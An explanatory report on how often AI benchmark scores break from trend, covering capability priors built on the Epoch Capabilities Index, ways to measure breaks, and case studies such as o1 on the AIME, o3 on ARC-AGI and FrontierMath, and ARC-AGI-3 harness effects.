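# How often AI benchmark results break from trend, and how heavy the tails of capability forecasts should be

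## What is a capability prior, and what counts as a break from the trend behind it?

A capability prior is a probability distribution over how capable a new AI model is, which an evaluator states before seeing the model's test results. Evaluators usually build one by extending the trend in earlier models' results. If the best models have improved at a steady pace for two years, the next one will probably be a little further along the same line, so the evaluator puts most of the probability near there. It is harder to decide how much probability to put far from the line. Some models have landed well above such lines, and an evaluator who had treated that as practically impossible would struggle to interpret the result.

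The trend behind a capability prior is drawn from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of real software bugs to fix. The score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. It measures success on those tasks under that test's conditions, including the harness, which is the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. People read the score as evidence of a broader ability, such as programming skill, but that inference can be wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, although two of the six led its overall ranking by benchmark results.

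### From a trend to a prior

The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score that any model has reached by a given date. A trend is a curve that an analyst fits to earlier frontier scores and extends forward. The simplest is a straight line with intercept *a* and slope *b*, which predicts a score of *a* + *bt* at date *t*. That prediction becomes the centre of the prior. The prior has width because past frontier scores scatter around the line, and because the line itself is uncertain when fitted to only a few points.

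Epoch AI publishes a prior of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from many benchmarks together. Using data from 1 September 2026, it drew a line through 13 models that each held the record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It then repeated the fit on 500 resampled versions of the scores, to allow for error in the scores themselves. Each refit gives a bell-shaped distribution for the next record, and the average of the 500 is the forecast:

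F(x | t) = (1/500) Σ F_ν((x − a − bt) / s)

Here *s* is the typical scatter around the line in one refit, and F_ν is the cumulative distribution function of the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For 3 September 2026, the trend was 165.3 and the 90% interval was 162.0 to 170.8. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. The forecast applies only to models that set a record. For a release that might be a smaller or cheaper model, the prior would need a lower centre and more width.

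### Tail weight

Tail weight is the amount of probability that a distribution places far from its centre. If a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom have the same centre and scale, the chance of a result more than 4 scale units above the centre is about 0.00003 (one in 32,000) under the normal and about 0.014 (one in 71) under the Student-t. Part of that gap arises because this Student-t has a standard deviation of 1.73 scale units, compared with 1 for the normal. But even when the two have equal standard deviations, the chance of a result more than 4 standard deviations above the centre is about a hundred times larger under the Student-t. The Student-t's tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom (ν) increase, and the distribution approaches the normal.

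Epoch's forecast already has somewhat heavy tails. A straight line through 13 points leaves 11 degrees of freedom, and at ν = 11 the chance of exceeding 4 units is about 0.001. The extra weight in the tails accounts only for the fact that 13 records are too few to estimate precisely how widely records scatter. The calculation still assumes that the next model will follow the same line. An evaluator who thinks the trend might break has to add probability for that separately, and the obvious guide to how much is the history of earlier breaks.

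### Why an evaluator wants one

AI developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the web notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used an ECI-type score in evaluating Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for such cases.

A test result alone does not settle which side of a threshold a model is on, because the test has a limited number of tasks and a poor harness can lower a capable model's score. The evaluator wants the probability that the true capability is above the threshold, given the result. Calculating it requires a prior, which is a probability for each capability level before the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each level after the test is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that a model at that level would have produced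 the result. Someone who relies on the score alone is in effect using a flat prior, which treats a model ten times beyond anything yet built as no less likely than a modest improvement. A prior based on the trend is more sensible. Its tails matter most when the measurement and the trend differ, because they determine how far a surprising score can change the evaluator's conclusion.

### How large is a break?

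A break is a result that falls further from the trend than the trend's stated uncertainty makes plausible. Measuring a break requires a unit of distance and a view of how far from the trend a result would ordinarily fall. Four measures are in use, and they can rank the same two results differently.

Percentage points are the simplest unit. A gain of 10 points on a test of 200 tasks means 20 more tasks solved, which anyone can check without a statistical model. But scores stop at 0 and 100, so a test on which earlier models already score 95% cannot show a large break, however much better the new model is. Epoch AI notes that at both ends of a benchmark, a wide range of capability corresponds to nearly the same score.

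Suppose the trend predicts 2% on one benchmark and 45% on another, and a new model scores 12% and 55%. Both results are 10 points above trend, but the model solves six times as many tasks as predicted on the first benchmark and only about a fifth more on the second. Log-odds capture this difference. The log-odds of a score *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). In log-odds, the first result is 1.90 above trend and the second is 0.40 above. Log-odds also make trends easier to extend, because frontier scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the ceiling, and the standard S-curve becomes a straight line in log-odds.

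Log-odds exaggerate small changes in scores near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 tasks, going from one correct answer to two is a gain of 0.70 in log-odds, which is more than the gain from 45% to 55%, and it could be luck on a single task. A score of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the size of the apparent break depends on the number chosen.

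Standardised surprise is the outcome minus the forecast's centre, divided by the forecast's stated spread. It comes closest to the definition of a break because it compares the miss with what the forecaster regarded as ordinary. It also has no units, so results from different benchmarks can be listed together. For Astra, the miss was 0.7 of a point. If we treat Epoch's interval as roughly normal, the spread is about 2.7 points and the surprise is about 0.3, which is too small to count as a break. The measure is only as good as the stated spread. A large value may mean that the forecaster stated too narrow a spread rather than that the model's result was unusual, and a very wide spread can hide a real break.

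The fourth measure is years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studied abrupt progress in many kinds of technology, used it because it applies equally to ship sizes and to explosives. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units amounts to 100 years of progress, but five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called discontinuities of at least 10 years substantial and those of at least 100 years large.

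The size of a break is easy to grasp in years of progress, but it depends on which earlier rate the researcher chooses. AI Impacts left that choice to the researcher's judgement, with rules of thumb that favoured linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly showed otherwise, and exponential growth in doubtful cases. It labelled a break "robust" only if the earlier trend had been clear, because a point that falls off a line through sparse or erratic data is not very surprising.

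The measure has two problems when applied to AI. When the earlier rate is close to zero, a small gain counts as decades of progress. If the frontier score rose from 0% to 1% in two years and the next model reaches 11%, that is 20 years of progress on a benchmark with two years of history. When the earlier rate is fast, even a large gain counts as little time. Epoch's line rises by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly four times the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5. AI Impacts' cut-offs would miss almost any jump that could happen on that scale, so months are a better unit.

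The table applies the measures to the invented example, for a forecaster who works in log-odds, states a spread of 0.5 and has seen scores rise by 1 a year.

| Measure | 2% to 12% | 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Log-odds | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Standardised surprise | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Years at the earlier rate | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A forecaster who worked in percentage points with a spread of 5 would have put the surprise at 2.0 in both cases. The number of years also depends on the scale. Near 2%, a rise of 1 a year in log-odds is about 2 percentage points a year, and a forecaster who extended that rate in a straight line would count the first jump as 5 years of progress instead of 1.9.

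### Placing models and benchmarks on one line

Trends on single benchmarks are short. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation, the stage at which the best models score near the ceiling, at one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out to join many short records into a long one, and the ECI grew out of their method. They give each model *m* a capability C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

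expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because capability and difficulty share a scale, two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and looked for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced those scores. They used no data on release dates or computing power, so the roughly straight line that appears when capability is plotted against time was not built into the equation.

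The formula also shows that the same gain in log-odds can reflect different gains in capability, depending on the benchmark's slope. Rearranged, it makes the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D), so a gain in capability is the gain in log-odds divided by the slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A jump of 1.90 in log-odds would correspond to about 24 ECI points on WeirdML and 9 on ARC-AGI. A moderate improvement in a model can therefore produce a large jump in its score on a steep benchmark.

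The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding a constant to every C and D, or stretching them all and shrinking the slopes to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues tied the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and has replaced the original least-squares fit with a Bayesian one that gives every other model a range of plausible values. Each new batch of results requires a new fit, which can change old scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 162 when Lee compared it with Astra. A shift of that size is harmless for most purposes, but it is larger than the miss for Astra. Anyone scoring a forecast should therefore check that the forecast and outcome come from compatible fits.

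A single number also averages over differences between skills. Astra's 166 combines 170 on mathematics with 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 reached 167. An evaluator with a threshold for one skill would need a prior for that skill, because the general index is only a rough substitute.

### No scale has a special claim

A more basic objection to measuring breaks on any such scale is that benchmark data cannot establish that equal gains are equally impressive. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI's units are arbitrary, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The data support an ordering of models reasonably well, but the distances between models depend on the assumed S-curve and on the further assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. A different curve might fit about as well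 and keep the models in nearly the same order, but change the gaps between them. The choice of tests also matters. If designers write new benchmarks around the skills in which current models differ most, the index gives those skills more weight, and part of an apparent acceleration may come from that change in weighting.

Progress looks different on other scales. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If that ratio held, 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by seven every year, so the same models would show linear progress on the ECI and exponential progress on the time horizon. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that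 OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. None of these measures is capability itself, and no experiment has shown that equal steps on any of them are equal steps in capability.

The objection is sound for statements such as "this jump was twice as large as that one", but it applies much less to a count of failed forecasts. If a result falls above a forecaster's 90% interval, it stays above it under any rescaling that preserves the order of values. People can still dispute whether a straight line on the original scale was a reasonable forecast. A break is therefore always relative to a trend and a scale, and anyone who claims that one occurred should name both.

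### Jumps, changes of slope and scatter

A result above the trend can reflect a level jump, a slope change or ordinary scatter, and each affects the next forecast differently. In a level jump, progress steps up once and then continues at its old rate, so the trend line needs a single upward shift. In a slope change, the rate of progress changes, and the old line falls further behind each month. Ordinary scatter requires no change to the forecast, because the trend was right and the model happened to score high. Scatter is harder to recognise in frontier scores because a record can never fall, so after a lucky high score the record stays flat until the trend catches up.

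A trend can jump and change slope at the same time. Epoch AI draws separate trend lines for reasoning models and other language models. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. When the first ones appeared in mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. It also rose faster, by 14 points a year compared with 6. A forecaster who noticed only the jump and moved the old line up by 4.7 points would still have been nearly 8 points too low a year later.

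Nobody can distinguish the three when the first surprising result appears. After one discontinuity, AI Impacts kept the old growth rate as its best guess, and it adopted a faster rate only after two in a row. Statistical detection is quicker but less accurate. Ho and colleagues generated artificial histories in which capability growth suddenly doubled, fitted a line with one bend to each, and looked for a sufficiently large rise in slope. With moderate noise, they detected the acceleration within two to three months when it affected all models. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also reported an acceleration in 38% of histories that had none, on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation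 window.

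## Which benchmarks broke from their trend, and by how much?

Most of the well-known jumps since September 2024 come from three families of tests: the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students; ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks; and FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. People usually quote these jumps as two scores, such as 3% one year and 85% the next. The two scores don't show how the gain was divided among models, which matters for a capability prior. Sometimes a single new model produced nearly all of the gain. In other cases several models each contributed a share, and an evaluator who updated the trend after every release would have seen only moderate surprises.

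Before the jump, most of these benchmarks were too new, or their scores too close to zero, for anyone to fit a trend and reliably estimate the spread around it. Most of the jumps therefore can't be measured by standardised surprise, only in percentage points and log-odds.

### o1 on the AIME

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, four months after it released GPT-4o. Each AIME math exam has 15 questions with whole-number answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 questions with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74.4%, a gain of 65 percentage points, or 3.3 in log-odds. (The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which would make the log-odds gain 3.1.) OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. o1-preview, the early version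 released that day, scored 44.6%, 35 percentage points and 2.1 in log-odds above GPT-4o's 9.3%.

Test-time compute explains part of the gain, but GPT-4o could not have matched o1 by answering each question more times. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each question, GPT-4o's score rose only to 13.4%, while o1's rose to 83.3%. The highest score in the announcement, 93%, came from ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function, so it is not comparable with GPT-4o's score from a single attempt.

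Memorised answers can also raise a score on a published exam. OpenAI later reported about 79% for o1 on the 2025 exam, which students sat after the model's release. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported about 80% on the 2024 exam for R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and test. So the high scores were not limited to one exam or one laboratory.

The size of the jump depends a great deal on the benchmark. From GPT-4o to o1, the gain in log-odds was 2.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems on which results had already surprised forecasters in 2022. It was 1.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, also tested o1 on that benchmark, and its *OpenAI o1 results* describes the scores as modest compared with o1's results on the AIME. The AIME had the most dramatic jump of these tests,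 so it is an unrepresentative measure of what o1 changed.

### All-or-nothing marking

A score can rise more sharply than the ability it measures. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in response to reports of "emergent" abilities that seemed to be absent in small models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. They pointed out that most of these reports used marking schemes with no partial credit. When they re-marked arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, scores improved gradually as model size increased.

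All-or-nothing marking could explain part of the jump in AIME scores from GPT-4o to o1. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and that one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 89% of the time will solve about 10% of the problems, roughly GPT-4o's score. One that gets each step right 98.5% of the time will solve about 74%, roughly o1's score. The problem score rises by 3.3 in log-odds, but the reliability of a single step rises by only 2.1. On these invented numbers, all-or-nothing marking accounts for about a third of the jump. The rest is real improvement, since the error rate per step still has to fall from 11% to 1.5% in four months.

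Jason Wei, a leading contributor to the earlier work on emergence, replied that people want the exact answer to a task like arithmetic, so credit for near misses is irrelevant. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance level until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scoring. Schaeffer's argument therefore applies to only some sudden improvements.

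An evaluator who predicts the score will be just as wrong whether or not right-or-wrong marking made the curve steep. But an evaluator who cares about the underlying ability should attribute part of the surprise to the test. The same discount applies to ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which also mark each answer as right or wrong.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019, and for years language models made almost no progress on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

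In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on 100 private tasks. It scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later estimated that it cost $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the smaller run.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the starting point, and other systems had already scored higher than GPT-4o's 5%. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives a maximum of 32% for o1-preview and o1, and 53% for a system by the researcher Jeremy Berman, who combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a genetic algorithm and a code interpreter. The table shows the gain from each of these scores to the two preview results, and to the 53% that the released version of o3 later reached.

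| Earlier score | To 75.7% (preview, 6 samples) | To 87.5% (preview, 1,024 samples) | To 53% (released o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5% | 71 points, 4.1 log-odds | 83 points, 4.9 log-odds | 48 points, 3.1 log-odds |
| o1, 32% | 44 points, 1.9 log-odds | 56 points, 2.7 log-odds | 21 points, 0.9 log-odds |
| Berman's system, 53% | 23 points, 1.0 log-odds | 35 points, 1.8 log-odds | none |

For a prior about models, o1 is the sensible baseline, because it was the previous model in the same line and Berman's result came from a purpose-built system. Starting from o1 already halves the jump in log-odds compared with the popular comparison, which starts from GPT-4o.

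Training on public tasks may account for some of the remainder. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said that this model had less test-time compute available, was tuned for chat and products, and was not trained directly on ARC-AGI. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finish first tend to be the easy ones.

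Since OpenAI changed the training, tuning and compute at once, nobody outside the company can tell which change lowered the released model's score by 20 or 30 points. But the level the preview reached was real. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest effort setting for $0.67 per task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The preview had reached the same level about 17 months earlier at nearly 7,000 times the price. A capability prior should therefore state the test-time budget it applies to, because forecasts for a $1 budget and a $5,000 budget predict different quantities.

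### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced a record on FrontierMath at the same launch. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every existing model scored under 2% and that o3, in "aggressive test-time compute settings", scored over 25%. Taken at face value, that is a jump of 23 points, or 2.8 in log-odds.

Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, ran its own test of o3 when OpenAI released the model in April 2025. The model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*), a jump of 8 points from 2%, or 1.7 in log-odds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more test-time compute, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The released model also differed from the one in the December demonstration.

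OpenAI's relationship to the benchmark raised a further doubt. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know these details. A holdout set allows a fair test because a developer cannot have trained on solutions it has never seen, but this one did not yet exist in January 2025, according to *bruce's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's report was accurate but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

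None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and scores of around 25% soon looked ordinary. Scientific American reported that by April 2025 Glazer had found that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve around 20% of the questions. Reasoning models clearly did much better on FrontierMath than their predecessors. The evidence for a jump to 25% in December 2024 is much weaker, because OpenAI ran the test itself, did not disclose the budget, and held the solutions to the problems.

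### ARC-AGI-2, a fast climb

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the grid format of the first version but uses rules with several steps, and a task takes a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the first version. The best models started near zero, and in April the released version of o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record at 84.6%. From a base of 3%, that is a gain of 82 points, or 5.2 in log-odds, in nine or ten months, much more than o1 gained on the AIME.

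But no single model made that jump. The record passed through roughly 9% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 2025), 16% (xAI's Grok 4, July), 45% (a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, November) and 54% (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, December). None of these steps was much larger than 1.5 in log-odds, less than half the size of o1's jump. A straight line in log-odds through the April and July 2025 scores is above the actual record in both November and February. The rise was extremely fast, but it was fast from the start, so a forecaster who kept the trend up to date would have had little cause for surprise after the summer of 2025.

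Training on similar tasks probably also contributed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the next version of the benchmark, describes how a developer could do this without seeing the private tasks. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the puzzles cover the space of possible tasks so densely that the private ones are no longer new to the model. The foundation believes this has happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

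Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC tasks as grids of integers, and the test prompt didn't name the benchmark or mention its colours. Gemini still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This shows that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not how much that contributed to its score. A result from the foundation's 2025 competition gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. A team from NVIDIA scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, using synthetic puzzles and further training at test time. o3, a far more general model, had scored 2.9%, though on a different private set.

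### ARC-AGI-3, one jump and a change of harness

ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and its format made the old practice material much less useful. Each of its environments is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The model receives no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. If a human baseline player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

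S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Later levels count for more than early ones, unfinished levels score zero, and the final score is an average over the environments. The official scores for models come from 55 semi-private environments. The record on this measure moved as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.18 |
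| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.84 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (Standard harness) | 62.7% | 0.52 |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July score, which is the clearest break in the series. Opus 5 scored 30.16%, while a straight line in log-odds through the March and June records would have given about 3.5% in late July. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its High setting, so a higher setting might have done better. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the official harness by the end of July, and Opus 5's score is still 22 points, or 1.6 in log-odds, above that.

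The step to Astra is slightly larger in points but only 1.4 in log-odds. A line through the March and July records would have predicted about 66% for early September, a little above Astra's 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a noticeable step-function change in capabilities. That is fair compared with the spring, but after the July result, Astra's score was about what the trend predicted.

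#### Scores near the floor

The early scores in this record are very noisy. In an environment with five levels, finishing only the first at human efficiency earns 1/15 of the environment's score, which adds 0.12 percentage points to an average over 55 environments. Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% is therefore equivalent to finishing about four first levels, and the 0.10% scored by xAI's Grok-4.20 to about one. First levels serve as tutorials, and according to *ARC-AGI-3*, even random play will sometimes solve them. This difference of about three easy levels puts the two models 1.6 apart in log-odds, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. Any trend fitted through such scores has a very uncertain slope. The jump to 30% is far too large to be luck of this kind, but its exact size in log-odds means little.

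Squaring the efficiency also makes progress look more abrupt. A model that improves from ten times the human number of actions to 1.5 times would go from 1% to 44% on a level. In practice, the foundation stops a run at five times the human count, so a finished level scores at least 4% and a slower solution scores zero.

The score rose mainly because models came to understand more of the games. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, but it found that a frontier model tends to play about as efficiently as a human once it understands a game. Squaring therefore exaggerated the jump less than it would have if models had improved mainly by wasting fewer moves.

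#### What the harness adds

The harness had a larger effect than the marking. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves were cut from the history as the record grew. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that keeps earlier reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public environments then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds with no change to the model, as large as the step from Opus 5 to Astra. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize found the same pattern in later tests.

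ARC Prize tested Astra on two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI's settings do. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, where it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

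Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses as well as different models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW had printed the comparison itself. The 99.9% may well be the better guide to what Astra can do with proper support, but it isn't a break from trend because there was no earlier series of official scores on that harness.

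The Standard results are not fully comparable either. At the start of June 2026, ARC Prize rewrote its system prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, leaving no notes for later turns. The new prompt explicitly told models that their notes would carry over. ARC Prize did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The March record belonged to a Claude model, which did not have this problem, so the change probably had little effect on the series of records. But it makes the low early scores of GPT and Gemini models an unreliable baseline.

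The jump on the Standard harness may have come partly from better note-taking. If a model can remember only what it writes down, learning to write better notes could raise its score on many games at once, even if it were only moderately better at working out rules. The foundation singled out Astra's notes for their precision and density, and the near-perfect scores on the other harness show that much of the remaining difficulty was memory. Whether this makes the jump an artefact depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Keeping good notes is a real skill, but an evaluator with a threshold for planning or reasoning should not treat July's full 29-point gain as progress in those skills.

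The private environments protect against memorised solutions, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones. A developer could still have trained on large numbers of invented games in the same style. No one has shown that this happened with Opus 5 or Astra, but the history of ARC-AGI-2 makes it a reasonable suspicion.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

In July 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier to FrontierMath, with 50 research-level math problems. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3%, by o4-mini, while several other leading models scored zero. Other accounts put the starting record at about 5%, but the difference is less than one problem, since 6.3% is 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The rise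 from 6.3% is 91 points, or 6.4 in log-odds, which is more than in any other case here except the mismatched comparison of Astra with Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Again there were models in between. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November 2025. Extending a straight line in log-odds from July to November gives about 80% by September 2026. That forecast is crude because it rests on a handful of solved problems, but it suggests that scores were already climbing steeply before Astra and ended above the trend. It is hard to establish how much of the remaining gain Astra added in one step, because Epoch changed the test in the meantime.

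In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on each problem, because models were increasingly running into the old limit. This may explain part of the rise to 19%. Technical failures also lowered some early scores. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, with API errors on 8 of the 48 problems.

The second change was to the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share at 42% across all tiers. Epoch published a corrected set in June. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those 41.

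That score may have been impossible on the original set. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have been denied credit for up to 19 of the 50 problems. The correction can therefore explain how scores could approach 100%, but it barely changes the starting point. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 private ones and o4-mini had no chance of getting credit for any of them, it would have solved 3 of the remaining 29, or about 10%. The rise from there to 97.6% is 5.9 in log-odds, compared with 6.4 without this adjustment.

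OpenAI also funded this tier and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. There is no sign in the results that this access helped. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems over two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were among the 20 held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI had never received. The model therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, although the numbers are small. Astra's score is also reassuring, because it missed only one problem in total and therefore at most one held-out problem.

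### How well the cases survive

The grades in the table reflect whether one model made the jump, whether someone other than the developer confirmed it under comparable conditions, and how much of it is left after allowing for marking, floor effects, training and budget. They measure the jump only as a break from trend, so a jump with a low grade can still be a very important change in what models can do.

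| Case | Scores | Points | Log-odds | One model or several | After the checks | Grade as a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on the AIME, September 2024 | 9.3% to 74.4% | 65 | 3.3 | One | Held on a new exam, and another laboratory matched it; all-or-nothing marking may inflate it by about a third | Strong |
| Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | 1.5% to 30.16% | 29 | 3.3 | One | The benchmark's owner measured it; the size is uncertain because the base is near zero, and better note-taking may explain part | Strong, size uncertain |
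| o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | 32% to 75.7% | 44 | 1.9 | One | The owner measured it, but OpenAI had trained on public tasks; the released model reached 53%, a gain of 21 points and 0.9 | Moderate |
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | under 2% to over 25% | 23 | 2.8 | One | Epoch measured about 10% for the released model, a gain of 8 points and 1.7 | Weak at the claimed size |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026 | 6.3% to 97.6% | 91 | 6.4 | Several | Most of the rise survives the corrected problems; the last step is hard to isolate | Moderate, mainly a climb |
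| ARC-AGI-2, spring 2025 to February 2026 | 3.0% to 84.6% | 82 | 5.2 | Several | No step much above 1.5; the owner suspects dense training on similar tasks | Weak, a climb |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness, September 2026 | 30.16% to 62.7% | 33 | 1.4 | One | Close to the line through the March and July records | Weak |
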